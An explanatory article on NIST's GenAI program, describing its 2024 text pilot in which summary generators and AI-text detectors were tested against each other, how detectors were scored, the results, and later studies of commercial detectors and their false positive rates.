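# NIST GenAI: the US program that tests generative AI and detectors of AI-made content

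## What is NIST GenAI, and why was it created?

NIST GenAI is a US government program that tests AI systems that generate text, images and other media, as well as systems that try to distinguish such media from human work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, announced the program on 29 April 2024 and runs it through its Information Technology Laboratory. Teams from universities, companies and government enter their systems voluntarily. NIST supplies the test material, scores their submissions and publishes the results.

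NIST is a measurement and standards agency, not a regulator. Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, described its mission as promoting American innovation and competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology. She also described its main AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, as a voluntary resource. A bad score in GenAI therefore has no legal effect. NIST cannot take a weak detector off the market or make a company label its chatbot's output, but it can give buyers and researchers a figure that did not come from the seller.

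NIST GenAI's 2024 pilot tested text generators and detectors. A generator is an AI system that tries to produce content people would take for human work. A detector, which NIST calls a "discriminator", gives each item a score from 0 (human-made) to 1 (AI-made). In the pilot, a generator received a topic and 25 news articles and had to write a summary of at most 250 words. The sample summary that NIST (2024) showed to prospective teams covers governments' disputes with Amnesty International, including the Kenyan government's complaint that the group ignored the rights of murdered police officers and Rwandan officials' claim that it was a mouthpiece for Hutu hardliners.

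Suppose a generator and a person each write a summary on that topic. NIST removes the labels and gives both summaries to a detector. If the detector scores the machine's summary 0.9 and the person's 0.2, it has correctly identified the machine's. If the scores are 0.1 and 0.2, the generator has fooled the detector, which rated the machine's summary as more likely to be human-written than the person's.

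### The order on synthetic content

The program grew out of Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.5 of the order dealt with the risks of "synthetic content", its term for media made or altered by AI. The section aimed to build up the ability to identify and label synthetic content, and to establish the authenticity and provenance of the federal government's own digital content (Federal Register, 2023). Provenance means the record of where content came from and what anyone has done to it since.

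The work was to proceed in steps. Within 240 days, which ran out on 26 June 2024, the Secretary of Commerce had to send a report to the White House budget office and the president's national security adviser. The report had to identify existing standards, tools and practices, and the prospects for better ones, for six purposes:

- authenticating content and tracking its provenance
- labeling synthetic content, for instance with watermarks
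- detecting synthetic content
- preventing AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent
- testing the software used for any of these purposes
- auditing and maintaining synthetic content

Commerce then had 180 days to turn the report into guidance, and the budget office had 180 more to tell agencies how to label and authenticate what they publish. If everyone had used the full time, the budget office would have acted in June 2025, five months after President Trump revoked the order.

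The idea of a contest between generators and detectors seems to have been NIST's own. Section 4.5 did not call for one. Its fifth purpose comes closest, but it called for a survey of ways to test software, not the tests themselves. *Launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks*, NIST's web page on its duties under the order, lists GenAI under section 4.1, which covered facilities for testing AI and benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm. The program's subject therefore matches section 4.5, but its formal basis is the general testing duties in section 4.1.

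### What NIST knew about spotting AI content

NIST set out the state of the art in a companion document, NIST AI 100-4, which it published in draft on the day it announced GenAI and finalized that November. The Department of Commerce said the draft complemented the separate report that section 4.5 required for the White House. The final version, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), covers the same six purposes. It divides the technical methods into recording provenance, which has to happen when the content is made or edited, and detecting synthetic content afterwards.

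One way to record provenance is a watermark, a signal inside the content. It can be visible, like a logo across a photograph, or hidden, like tiny changes to pixel values. Text is harder to mark because it has less room for a hidden signal and small changes are easier to notice. One method marks text as a language model generates it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, a formula sorts the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the model then favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the formula can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce. The method fails where the model has little choice of words, as in completing "1 + 1 =", and rewording the text can remove the signal.

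The other way is metadata, information attached to a file about when, how and with what tool somebody made it. A digital signature can show who vouched for the metadata and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the metadata was true. Social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads, and text copied from one program into another generally carries none. Watermarks and metadata also both depend on cooperation, which is a serious limit when someone intends to deceive. A person running a freely available model can leave the watermark off.

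Detection can mean looking for these marks. Without them, it has to rely on the content itself, and NIST distinguished two approaches. Automated detectors look for traces of generation, such as irregular pixel patterns in an image or unusually predictable wording in a text. Human-assisted methods use experts or paid crowd workers, who either judge the content themselves or check the software's judgment. Studies disagree about how well people can identify generated text. In one 2023 study, experienced chatbot users classified answers correctly between 61% and 100% of the time, depending on language and subject, while another study from the same year found that people's judgments of text were no better than chance.

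Automated detectors tended to do best on output from the generators they had trained on, but a user rarely knows which generator produced a suspicious item. NIST cited a 2023 paper in which image detectors were only 61% to 70% accurate on output from unfamiliar generators. It said the effectiveness of text detection was a matter of "ongoing debate" and noted that many studies blamed the lack of standardized tests and datasets.

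This is the gap that a testing program can fill. When each developer chooses its own texts, its own generators and its own cut-off score, two published accuracy figures may have nothing to do with each other. NIST listed what a more informative test would need:

- human and synthetic samples that resemble what the detector will meet in use, in subject, language and length
- attempts at evasion, such as paraphrasing
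- output from generators the detector has never seen
- attention to false positives, since teachers had already wrongly accused students of cheating on the strength of a detector's verdict

It added that building datasets to this standard was difficult even for narrow uses. An open contest solves part of the problem easily, because every detector is tested on the same items and the competing teams keep supplying output from new generators. It does less to make the tests realistic, since a detector that does well on news summaries may still do badly on student essays.

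NIST also credited three people who worked on GenAI with contributions to the report: George Awad, Peter Fontana and Yooyoung Lee, who led the program.

### The launch of April 2024

The announcement came at the order's 180-day mark, as part of a package. Alongside GenAI, NIST released four draft documents and asked for public comments by 2 June:

- NIST AI 600-1, a profile of the risks of generative AI to accompany the AI Risk Management Framework. The Department of Commerce counted 13 risks in it and more than 400 actions that developers could take.
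- NIST SP 800-218A, on secure software development for generative AI and other powerful models, including how to check training data for tampering.
- NIST AI 100-4, on synthetic content.
- NIST AI 100-5, a plan for working with other countries on AI standards.

In *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, Miller (2024) judged the four drafts "substantial but incremental". GenAI, by contrast, was a program of experiments. The Department of Commerce said NIST would issue a series of "challenge problems" to measure what generative AI can and cannot do, and would use the results to promote information integrity and guide responsible use of digital content. One goal was to help people determine whether a human or an AI had produced a text, image, video or recording. The results would also inform the AI Safety Institute, which NIST had recently set up to test advanced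 models.

NIST GenAI exists to measure systems that other people build, though NIST did write simple baseline systems for comparison. Some of the press took it for a plan to build detectors, as in SiliconANGLE's *NIST announces new initiative to create systems that can detect AI-generated content* (2024). The same article quoted an analyst, Holger Mueller, who pointed out that what becomes of NIST's ideas depends partly on whether industry takes them up. This matters for NIST GenAI because a contest can rank only the systems that enter it.

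NIST also tested the generators, and *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. The first is trust, because people can better judge how far to rely on machines for summarizing if a machine's summaries are indistinguishable from a person's. The second is security, since an adversary might use a generator that defeats detectors. A summary that fools every detector is therefore both a success for the generator and a security concern. *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results* (Lee and Iyer, 2025) likewise describes both the hope that AI will write as well as people or better and the need to guard against the consequences.

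It also need not be a false summary. The pilot tested only whether text could pass for human. NIST planned to test believability in a second stage and perhaps factual accuracy later.

### Where the method came from

NIST has evaluated AI systems since the late 1960s, starting with automated fingerprint identification, according to its web page *SI measurement and evaluation*. (The page now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) It has since run hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of systems. Many follow a pattern that NIST described to prospective GenAI teams when it introduced ARIA, a sister program that also studies how people use AI. The organizers pick one hard problem, let any team join, build a research community around the problem and make the output available for later research. Three earlier evaluation series clearly influenced GenAI's format and, in some cases, its staffing.

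The oldest is the Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC, which NIST has run since 1992 to compare search systems. Every team runs the same queries on the same documents and submits its results. NIST's assessors judge whether the documents found are relevant, and the participants then meet to compare methods. GenAI also uses shared test data, central scoring and a closing meeting, which for the text pilot was a workshop on 26 March 2025. Ian Soboroff of NIST's Retrieval Group, who has long led TREC, advised the GenAI team and co-wrote *2024 NIST Generative AI (GenAI)* with Lee, Awad and colleagues, which sets out the test plan for detectors. Awad runs TRECVID, the offshoot of TREC for video.

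The summarizing task is modeled on the Document Understanding Conferences, which NIST held from 2001 to 2007. At the last conference, systems received a topic and 25 news articles and wrote summaries of up to 250 words, the same article count and word limit as in the GenAI pilot. People summarized the same articles, and NIST could judge the quality of the systems' summaries by comparing them with the human ones. GenAI also uses human summaries to test whether detectors can tell them apart from machine-written ones. The staff connection is looser here and runs through the Retrieval Group, which organized the conferences.

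The detection side resembles NIST's media forensics challenges, which began in 2017 with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and later continued as an open series. In those challenges, software looked for manipulated images and video. Each system gave every item a confidence score without access to the answer key, and NIST measured how well the scores separated altered items from untouched ones. GenAI uses the same blind scoring and a similar style of measurement, and like the open series, it posts results on a public leaderboard. Lee worked on the forensics challenges, as did Haiying Guan, whom Lee and Iyer list among the GenAI team.

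GenAI added a feedback loop in which each side's output becomes the other side's test. In TREC, the documents do not change in response to the search engines, and in the forensics challenges a separate data team, rather than rival contestants, prepared the manipulated images. Iyer and colleagues report that in the GenAI pilot, NIST's own baseline generators wrote summaries for the detectors' first round. The detectors' second test included summaries that outside generator teams had submitted in their first round, and the third included those from the generators' second round. The generator teams could see from the detectors' scores how well their summaries had evaded detection, and both sides could adjust before the next round.

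NIST calls this a "generative adversarial" framework, after a way of training AI in which one network learns to fool another. In GenAI, however, the teams adjust their systems themselves over months.

The loop addresses a weakness that NIST had noted in one-off tests, where defenses that worked against one set of attacks later failed against others. It also makes progress harder to judge, because if detectors score better in the third round than in the first, they may have improved, or the newer summaries may have been easier to catch. NIST kept the earlier summaries in each new test set so that some of the material stayed the same.

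## How do the pilots test generators and detectors, and who took part?

In an FAQ for prospective teams, NIST (2024) said the text pilot's primary aim was to build and test the infrastructure for later evaluations, and its secondary aim was to make a preliminary assessment of generators and detectors. NIST encouraged teams to submit their output however well their systems performed, so the entries were not necessarily the best available in 2024.

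### The summarizing task

Each topic was a request for information, which a generator had to answer from the 25 or so articles without human help. Iyer and colleagues report that NIST told teams to write for a supervisory information analyst who needed the summary to make a decision. NIST rejected summaries over 250 words and gave no bonus for shorter ones.

NIST screened the summaries for toxic language and used automatic quality measures to compare them with the source articles. It judged a generator's success by how hard it was for detectors to tell its summaries from human ones, not by the quality measures.

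Detectors received the summaries without the articles, so they had to go by the writing and could not check for omissions or factual errors. A fluent summary that misreported its sources could therefore do as well against them as an accurate one.

NIST's *GenAI T2T Discriminators Evalplan* (2024) barred detector teams from training or tuning their systems on the test set, and from reading the summaries themselves to work out who had written them. It also required each system to score every summary independently of the others. Without that rule, a system could have compared all the summaries on one topic to find the odd ones out, which a user with a single suspicious text cannot do.

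Every text was written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. Lee and colleagues excluded mixed cases, such as a person's draft that a chatbot had rephrased or corrected. This keeps the answer key simple, but it leaves out a very common way of using AI to write.

### The human summaries

Iyer and colleagues trace the articles to the website of the Document Understanding Conferences but do not name the year, which is almost certainly 2007. NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* matches the pilot in its article count, word limit, 45 topics and four human summaries per topic, and its instructions to the systems are nearly word for word the same. NIST's plan for the text detectors also gives "D0701" as a sample topic number, in the style of the 2007 conference. One topic from that conference, D0715D, shown in Dang's *Document Understanding Conference DUC 2007*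 (2007), covers which countries have signed the treaty banning land mines, which have refused and why, and how effective the treaty has been.

Ten NIST assessors wrote the 180 human summaries about 17 years before the pilot began. The articles they summarized date from 1996 to 2000 and come from the Associated Press, the New York Times and China's Xinhua News Agency. The human summaries scored high when NIST graded how well each summary answered its topic on a scale of 1 to 5. The lowest-scoring assessor averaged 4.5, while the best automatic system of the day averaged 3.4.

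The old summaries are useful because nobody could have used a chatbot to write them in 2007. But ten assessors are a small sample of human writers, and a detector that had learned their habits might do worse on other people's writing. According to NIST's *DUC 2007 Past Data*, researchers could obtain data from the conference, some of it by filing a user agreement, so a team could have seen the same summaries before the pilot. There is no sign that any team exploited this.

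### Rounds and test sets

Generators had two rounds of testing and detectors had three. NIST's baseline generators were two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Each wrote four summaries per topic, to match the four written by people. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not take in enough text at once for some topics, so it summarized only 27 of the 45.

The outside generator teams then worked on ten topics in their first round and all 45 in their second. Each submission contained one summary per topic, so the first round's 27 submissions added 270 summaries and the second round's 21 added 945. The counts below are cumulative.

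| Test set | Topics | AI summaries by teams | AI summaries by NIST's baselines | All AI summaries | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 64 | 64 | 40 |
| 2 | 25 | 270 | 160 | 430 | 100 |
| 3 | 45 | 1,215 | 288 | 1,503 | 180 |

The share of human-written texts fell from 38% in the first test set to 11% in the third. In that last round, a detector that called every text AI-made would have been right 89% of the time, so simple accuracy would have been a poor measure of how well detectors worked.

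NIST ran existing detection software on the generator teams' summaries and posted the results on the generator leaderboard, so those teams got some feedback without waiting for the detector teams. NIST had set the last detector deadline for 13 December 2024, but the final submissions came in on 27 January 2025.

### How NIST scored the detectors

Turning a detector's score into a verdict requires a cutoff, such as treating every text that scores above 0.5 as AI-made. A lower cutoff catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human text. The true positive rate is the share of AI texts that the detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other for every possible cutoff.

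NIST's main measure was the area under this curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. To calculate it, compare every AI text with every human text:

AUC = (pairs in which the AI text scores higher + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

An AUC of 1 means that every AI text scored above every human text, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

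NIST also used two versions of the Brier score, a measure that originated in weather forecasting. They show how far the scores are from the right answers, which are 1 for AI texts ("targets") and 0 for human texts ("nontargets"). If p is the score that the detector gives a text, then:

BrierT = average of (1 − p)² over the AI texts

BrierN = average of p² over the human texts

Both range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A detector that answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25 on both. Iyer and colleagues consider a detector with a BrierN above 0.25 poorly calibrated, meaning that a user cannot rely on its scores as probabilities.

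Suppose a detector gives three AI texts scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three human texts scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. There are nine pairs. The AI texts with 0.9 and 0.8 beat all three human texts, while the one with 0.4 beats only two, so AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The Brier scores are:

BrierT = (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.6²) ÷ 3 = 0.137

BrierN = (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ÷ 3 = 0.18

With a cutoff of 0.5, this detector misses one AI text and wrongly flags one human text.

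Suppose a detector gives every AI text a score of 0.95 and every human text 0.90. Its AUC is a perfect 1, because every AI text scores higher than every human text, and its BrierT is excellent at 0.0025. But its BrierN is 0.81, and with a cutoff of 0.5 it labels every human text as AI-written. A cutoff of 0.92 would classify every text correctly, but a teacher with only one essay and its score of 0.90 couldn't know to use it.

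NIST's original plan for the text detectors did not include Brier scores. By July 2024, NIST was telling teams that the scores were "coming soon" and asking each team to put its recommended cutoff in the name of its output file.

Combining the two Brier scores into one requires assuming what share of a detector's input texts will be AI-made. People seldom know that share, so they assume half. Keeping the scores separate avoids this assumption and lets a user who is worried about false accusations look at BrierN alone.

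### How a generator could succeed

A generator could succeed by writing summaries that detectors scored the same as human ones, which gives an AUC of about 0.5, or by writing summaries that detectors rated as more human than the human ones. The second result pushes AUC below 0.5 and, if the scores are close to zero, BrierT towards 1.

The human texts in the example above scored 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If a generator's three summaries get the same three scores, AUC is exactly 0.5 and the detector cannot separate them from the human texts. If all three get 0.05 instead, AUC is 0 and BrierT is 0.90. The detector now scores every machine summary below every human text, so anyone who knew this could reverse its scores and pick out every machine summary. A generator can therefore deceive a detector without writing the way people do.

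Lee and Iyer gave a practical reason for a generator team to aim for low detector scores. The AUC depends partly on the human texts in the test set, which the team cannot control. But the team can try to write text that any detector will score low, so that a user with a cutoff of 0.5 takes it for human.

An AUC of 0.5 can also mean that the detector is bad, because a detector that assigns scores at random will get about 0.5 against any generator. A generator's success is convincing only if it is achieved against detectors that can identify other generators' output.

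### Who took part

Only organizations could enter, whether from the United States or abroad. Because generator teams were supplying data for NIST to pass on, they also had to sign a data transfer agreement, whose terms NIST would not change. Approval took one to two weeks for generator teams and a day or two for detector teams.

Lee and Iyer counted 172 registrants from 83 organizations, but only six teams entered generators and 11 entered detectors. About half of these teams had left by the last round.

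| Round | Generator teams | Generator submissions | Detector teams | Detector submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 27 | 11 | 50 |
| 2 | 3 | 21 | 8 | 137 |
| 3 | none planned | none planned | 6, plus NIST | 161, including 1 by NIST |
| Total | 6 | 48 | 11 | 348 |

NIST published the results under codes such as "804fe" instead of names. Three of the generator teams were academic and three came from industry. Of the detector teams, four were academic, six came from industry and one came from government. Four teams entered both generators and detectors, and NIST excluded from its analysis any pairing of a team's detector with its own generator.

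The published counts differ slightly, though not in ways that matter much for the results. Iyer and colleagues report 14 participating organizations but list 13 team codes in their tables. NIST's own baseline entry might explain the difference, though they do not say so. They also report 13 countries, where Lee and Iyer reported 14, and list 47 generator submissions in their appendix instead of 48.

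The uneven number of submissions per team matters more, because a team's best result out of dozens probably overstates how well its system works. Three detector teams made 299 of the 348 detector submissions, and one of the three, from industry, made 147. The leaderboard updated automatically after each scored submission, so a team could see how one version had done before sending in the next. NIST banned tuning with the test data, but teams still got this feedback.

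One industry team made 29 of the 47 listed generator submissions. Twelve of these covered ten topics each and 17 covered all 45, for a total of 885 summaries, or 59% of all the AI text in the third test set. The overall scores from that round therefore depend heavily on how well detectors performed on this team's output. NIST also scored every detector against each generator submission separately, which helps, but most of those submissions came from the same team.

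It is hard to say how the participants' systems compared with the best available. Participants are identified by code, so it is unclear whether any well-known commercial detector took part. Lee and Iyer listed the participation of frontier modelers (developers of the most advanced models) among the pilot's challenges and said that having more of them take part would help.

### The image pilot

NIST intended to repeat the exercise with images. In July 2024 it told teams that generators would produce "high-quality mugshots and artwork-like images", and that detectors would have to distinguish them from photographs of real people and real artworks.

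By the following March the task had changed, and in its plan for generator teams, NIST (2025) asked for realistic pictures of people, like those ordinary internet users upload. Each topic would be a written description of up to three sentences. The sample topic describes "an image of young man with glasses looking upward to the sky". Other topics could include age, facial expression, clothing, lighting, weather or background.

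A generator could submit up to ten images per topic. One had to be made from NIST's description exactly as written. For the other nine, the system could automatically rewrite the description and add one or two sample pictures, but it had to use the same prompt for all nine and vary only the random number that starts the generation. This would have let NIST compare generators on the same prompt and see how much each one improved with a better prompt.

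The companion plan for detector teams, also from NIST (2025), classed photographs and frames from videos or films as human-made. NIST would score the detectors as in the text pilot. Team members were not allowed to look at the images to help their systems.

Images can reveal their origin in ways that plain text cannot, and NIST addressed some of these. It planned to strip metadata from the generated images before giving them to detectors, because the metadata might have identified the program that made each image. It also required the ten images for a topic to have ten different sizes, from a list that included widescreen film formats, presumably so that detectors could not use size and shape to tell which images were generated. Removing metadata does not remove a watermark hidden in the pixels, so a detector able to read one company's watermark could still have had an advantage on that company's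 images.

The plans excluded altered photographs, and therefore many deepfakes. As in the text pilot, each item was either wholly AI-made or not AI-made at all.

NIST does not appear to have completed the image pilot or published any results from it. In October 2026, NIST's program page listed publications only for the text pilot. It listed a 2026 image challenge, again for generators and detectors, as "Coming Soon", while new text and watermark challenges were already under way.

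## What did the text pilot find, and can AI-written text be reliably detected?

The best detectors in the text pilot separated AI summaries from human ones almost perfectly, while others did no better than guessing. Later studies of commercial detectors found similar results. The good ones catch nearly all unaltered AI text and rarely flag human text written before chatbots existed. They are much less reliable when an AI has edited a person's writing or when someone has disguised AI-written text.

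### Round 1: the baseline generators

In the first round, 50 detector submissions were tested on summaries by NIST's two baseline generators. Iyer and colleagues report that submission 6655b, from an academic team, reached an AUC of 0.996 against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.000 against GPT-4. Its BrierN was 0.051, so it also correctly gave most human summaries low scores. Several other submissions had AUCs below 0.5, and the lowest listed was 0.34.

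Team 6655b also entered one of the worst submissions, which gave every summary, human or machine, a score at or near zero. As a result, its AUC against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 0.48 and its BrierT was 1, the maximum.

GPT-4's summaries were no harder to detect than those of the less advanced GPT-3.5 Turbo. NIST found no statistically significant difference between the two models in AUC (p = 0.11) or BrierT (p = 0.07). If anything, the strong detectors did better against GPT-4, since all 12 submissions that NIST lists as doing well against GPT-3.5 Turbo had a higher AUC against GPT-4. The comparison is rough because GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized only six of the ten topics.

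### Rounds 2 and 3: unfamiliar generators

The second round included summaries from outside teams' generators. Most detectors had a low AUC against some of these generators, but for only a few of those did most detectors also score the summaries as human.

An industry team coded b3cd9, which made one detector submission per round, stood out in the third round. Its detector in that round, number 409, had an AUC of about 0.997 against 26 of the 49 generator entries, including GPT-4 and entries from five of the six outside teams. NIST's table of the strongest results seems to have its two columns of submission numbers swapped. The printed table lists 26 different detector submissions for b3cd9, but the appendix lists 409 as the team's only one in that round and the other numbers as generator submissions. The table includes only near-perfect results, so 409 may also have done reasonably well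 against the other 23 entries.

Detector 409 seems to have mistaken only one of the 180 human summaries for AI writing. Against most of the 26 generators, it achieved an AUC of 0.9972, which is what a detector gets if it scores all the AI summaries and one human summary near 1, and the other human summaries near 0. Its BrierN of 0.0062 also fits that explanation.

NIST also lists 27 pairings in which the generator clearly won, with an AUC of 0.5 or less and a BrierT of at least 0.99. The list includes all six generator teams and GPT-4, but only ten of the 161 detector submissions, so many of these wins may be due more to weak detectors than to strong generators. Five of those ten submissions came from team 6655b, which had the perfect score against GPT-4 in round 1.

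Detector submission 397, from the industry team 18126, is on both lists. Its AUC was 0.9972 against seven generator submissions and 0.4972 against four others. Those figures, with the Brier scores, suggest that it answered only 0 or 1, wrongly flagged one human summary as AI-written, caught every summary from the seven generators and missed every summary from the four. Someone who didn't know which generator might have written a suspicious text could not know whether this detector would work on it.

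### Did the detectors improve?

At NIST's March 2025 workshop, Lee and Iyer counted a detector as beating a generator if its AUC was above 0.5 and its BrierT below 0.25. By this rule, detectors won 52% of pairings in round 1, 56% in round 2 and 76% in round 3. Iyer and colleagues likewise concluded that detectors had improved, because the share of AUC scores close to 1 rose each round.

The win rates are weak evidence for this. The rule doesn't count false alarms, so a detector can win even if it scores most human summaries close to 1. The mix of detectors also changed, because five of the 11 teams had left by the third round, including one with a strong detector and one whose detector did worse than guessing against GPT-4. Team 18126 alone made 92 of the 161 submissions in that round, so its results dominate the average.

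The newer summaries may also have been easier to catch. All seven generator submissions that detector 397 caught came from the second round of one prolific team, 87a8c, and two of the four it missed came from that team's first round. Nearly a third of the summaries in the last test set were also in the previous one, which would allow a fairer comparison on identical texts, but Iyer and colleagues left the tracking of individual systems to a later publication.

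Better evidence comes from b3cd9, whose AUC against GPT-4 rose from 0.938 in round 1 to 0.997 in round 3. The generator was the same in both rounds, and there was no chance to pick the best of many submissions. The improvement is probably real, but it comes from only one team, and the later test covered more topics.

NIST was cautious about the results. Lee and Iyer presented them as descriptive statistics, without estimates of uncertainty, and warned that they might not carry over to actual use. They also said that some detector submissions did not look "real", including one that gave every text a score of 1, and that NIST would have to remove these before drawing inferences. The task was also narrow and excluded texts of mixed authorship, and Iyer and colleagues noted that some detectors may have been biased toward particular language patterns in the human summaries.

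### Is reliable detection possible in principle?

If generators keep getting better at writing like people, there might eventually be no difference for detectors to find. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector can perform, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. The TV is the largest difference, across all sets of possible texts, between the chance that a human text falls in the set and the chance that an AI text does. It is 0 if people and the machine produce the same texts equally often, and 1 if their texts never overlap.

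The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The best possible ROC curve therefore starts at a height of TV, rises in step with the false positive rate and stops at 1. The area under it gives the limit:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68. For a detector to catch 90% of AI texts while flagging only 1% of human ones, the TV must be at least 0.89.

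By the same formula, an AUC of 0.997 requires a TV of at least 0.92. So if the pilot's sample was representative, GPT-4's summaries were still very different from those of the NIST assessors.

Detection would become hopeless only if better models reduced the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that they would, and supported this with experiments on an artificial language and on four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The larger versions came closer to human web text. But GPT-2 was trained only to predict such text, whereas companies train chatbots further to be helpful, which doesn't necessarily make them write like ordinary people. The pilot's comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 shows no sign that the gap was closing.

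Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the formula but objected that it treats the detector as having only one sample. Small differences add up over many samples. Suppose human and AI writing differ only in one phrase, which appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones. The TV for one sentence is 0.2, and checking one sentence for the phrase gives an AUC of 0.60. Counting the phrase over 25 independent sentences raises the AUC to about 0.93, and over 100 sentences to 0.998.

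"On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection" shows that the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI text. Halving that distance therefore requires about four times as much text. Detection remains possible with enough text unless the two distributions are identical. In one experiment, giving a simple detector two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. However, a second theorem shows that more text is needed when samples are not independent, as with sentences from the same essay.

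The two results are compatible. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute, calls the first conclusion pessimistic because it ignores the length and number of texts. More text makes detection easier, but how much is available depends on the case. Someone investigating a suspected bot can collect hundreds of its posts, while a teacher may have one essay. The pilot was closer to the teacher's case, because each summary had at most 250 words and the rules prohibited comparing summaries with each other.

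### What independent studies found

The pilot identified detectors only by anonymous codes, but several research groups have since tested commercial detectors by name. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai with an open-source detector based on RoBERTa, the type of model behind one of NIST's baseline detectors. Their texts included news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews. Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages, and the other two commercial tools wrongly flagged at most 1% of longer human texts, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. All three were less accurate on passages under 50 words, as Chicago Booth noted. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago brief on the study, put the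 false positive rate of open-source tools at up to 78%.

Three newer tests used human texts from before ChatGPT, so that nobody could have had a chatbot's help with them:

- Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, used peer reviews of scientific papers and had models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write others.
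- Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used abstracts of academic articles and had Gemini 3 Flash write new ones from the articles.
- Epoch AI, a research group, used blogs, fiction and scientific writing by 99 authors. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reported the error rates.

| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Wholly AI-written texts caught |
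|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 98.3% |
| | GPTZero | 1% | 95.8% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 97% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | about 85% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | at least 99.3% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | at least 99.3% |
| | Originality.ai | 3.8% | at least 99.3% |

These results are better than many people would expect from the 2023 debate, and they involve much newer generators than the pilot did. One reason for caution is that old human texts may have been in the detectors' training data, as Saha and colleagues noted about their peer reviews.

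Human text that AI has edited is harder to classify. When Saha and colleagues had AI models correct the grammar and flow of human reviews without changing the content, Pangram labeled 3.1% of the results as AI-written and GPTZero 3.4%. Error rates were similar for reviews that a model had translated. When Karr and colleagues had a model improve human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Karr and colleagues asked for rewritten prose that sounded more human, whereas Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve structure and meaning. Flagging these texts is not simply a mistake, since the AI did choose some of the words. But a school or journal that allows such help cannot use the label to find people who broke its rules.

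Detectors are less consistent on disguised text. Saha and colleagues put AI-written reviews through a commercial service that rewords text to avoid detection. Pangram still labeled 45% of them AI-written and 48% mixed, while GPTZero labeled 87% AI-written. When Karr and colleagues disguised AI-written and AI-edited abstracts in a similar way, both detectors caught fewer than 4%. Epoch AI found that detection also got worse when a model imitated a particular author's style, without any rewording afterwards.

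There is less recent evidence on people writing in a second language. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* described an earlier study in which detectors flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English speakers. Karr and colleagues did not compare native and non-native writers, and the translated reviews in the other study differ from English that non-native speakers write unaided. Good average results for current detectors therefore do not show that this bias is gone.

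Recent writing is also hard to use as a test, because nobody knows for certain who used AI. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 15% of published abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 9%, up from none in 2013 to 2015. Some of those researchers surely used AI, but Pangram flagged 27% of abstracts in theology and 2% in chemistry, and the study cannot show how much of that gap comes from differences in AI use and how much from false alarms. The detectors do not always agree, either. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classed 108 of 500 articles as human after Pangram had labeled them all AI-written.

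### Why the false positive rate matters so much

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. A detector that catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones will correctly flag 90 essays. It will also flag 90 of the 900 that students wrote themselves, so half of all its accusations are wrong. The detection rate stays at 90% throughout this table:

| False positive rate | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are false |
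|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 3% | 90 | 27 | 23% |
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1 | 1% |

The share of accusations that are false also depends on how common AI writing is. If only ten of the 1,000 essays were AI-written, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would make about ten false accusations for every nine correct ones. Even a low false positive rate can hurt many people when a detector is used at a large scale. Saha and colleagues calculated that at a conference with 75,000 peer reviews, a rate of 0.1% could mean 75 false accusations, and 3% could mean 2,250.

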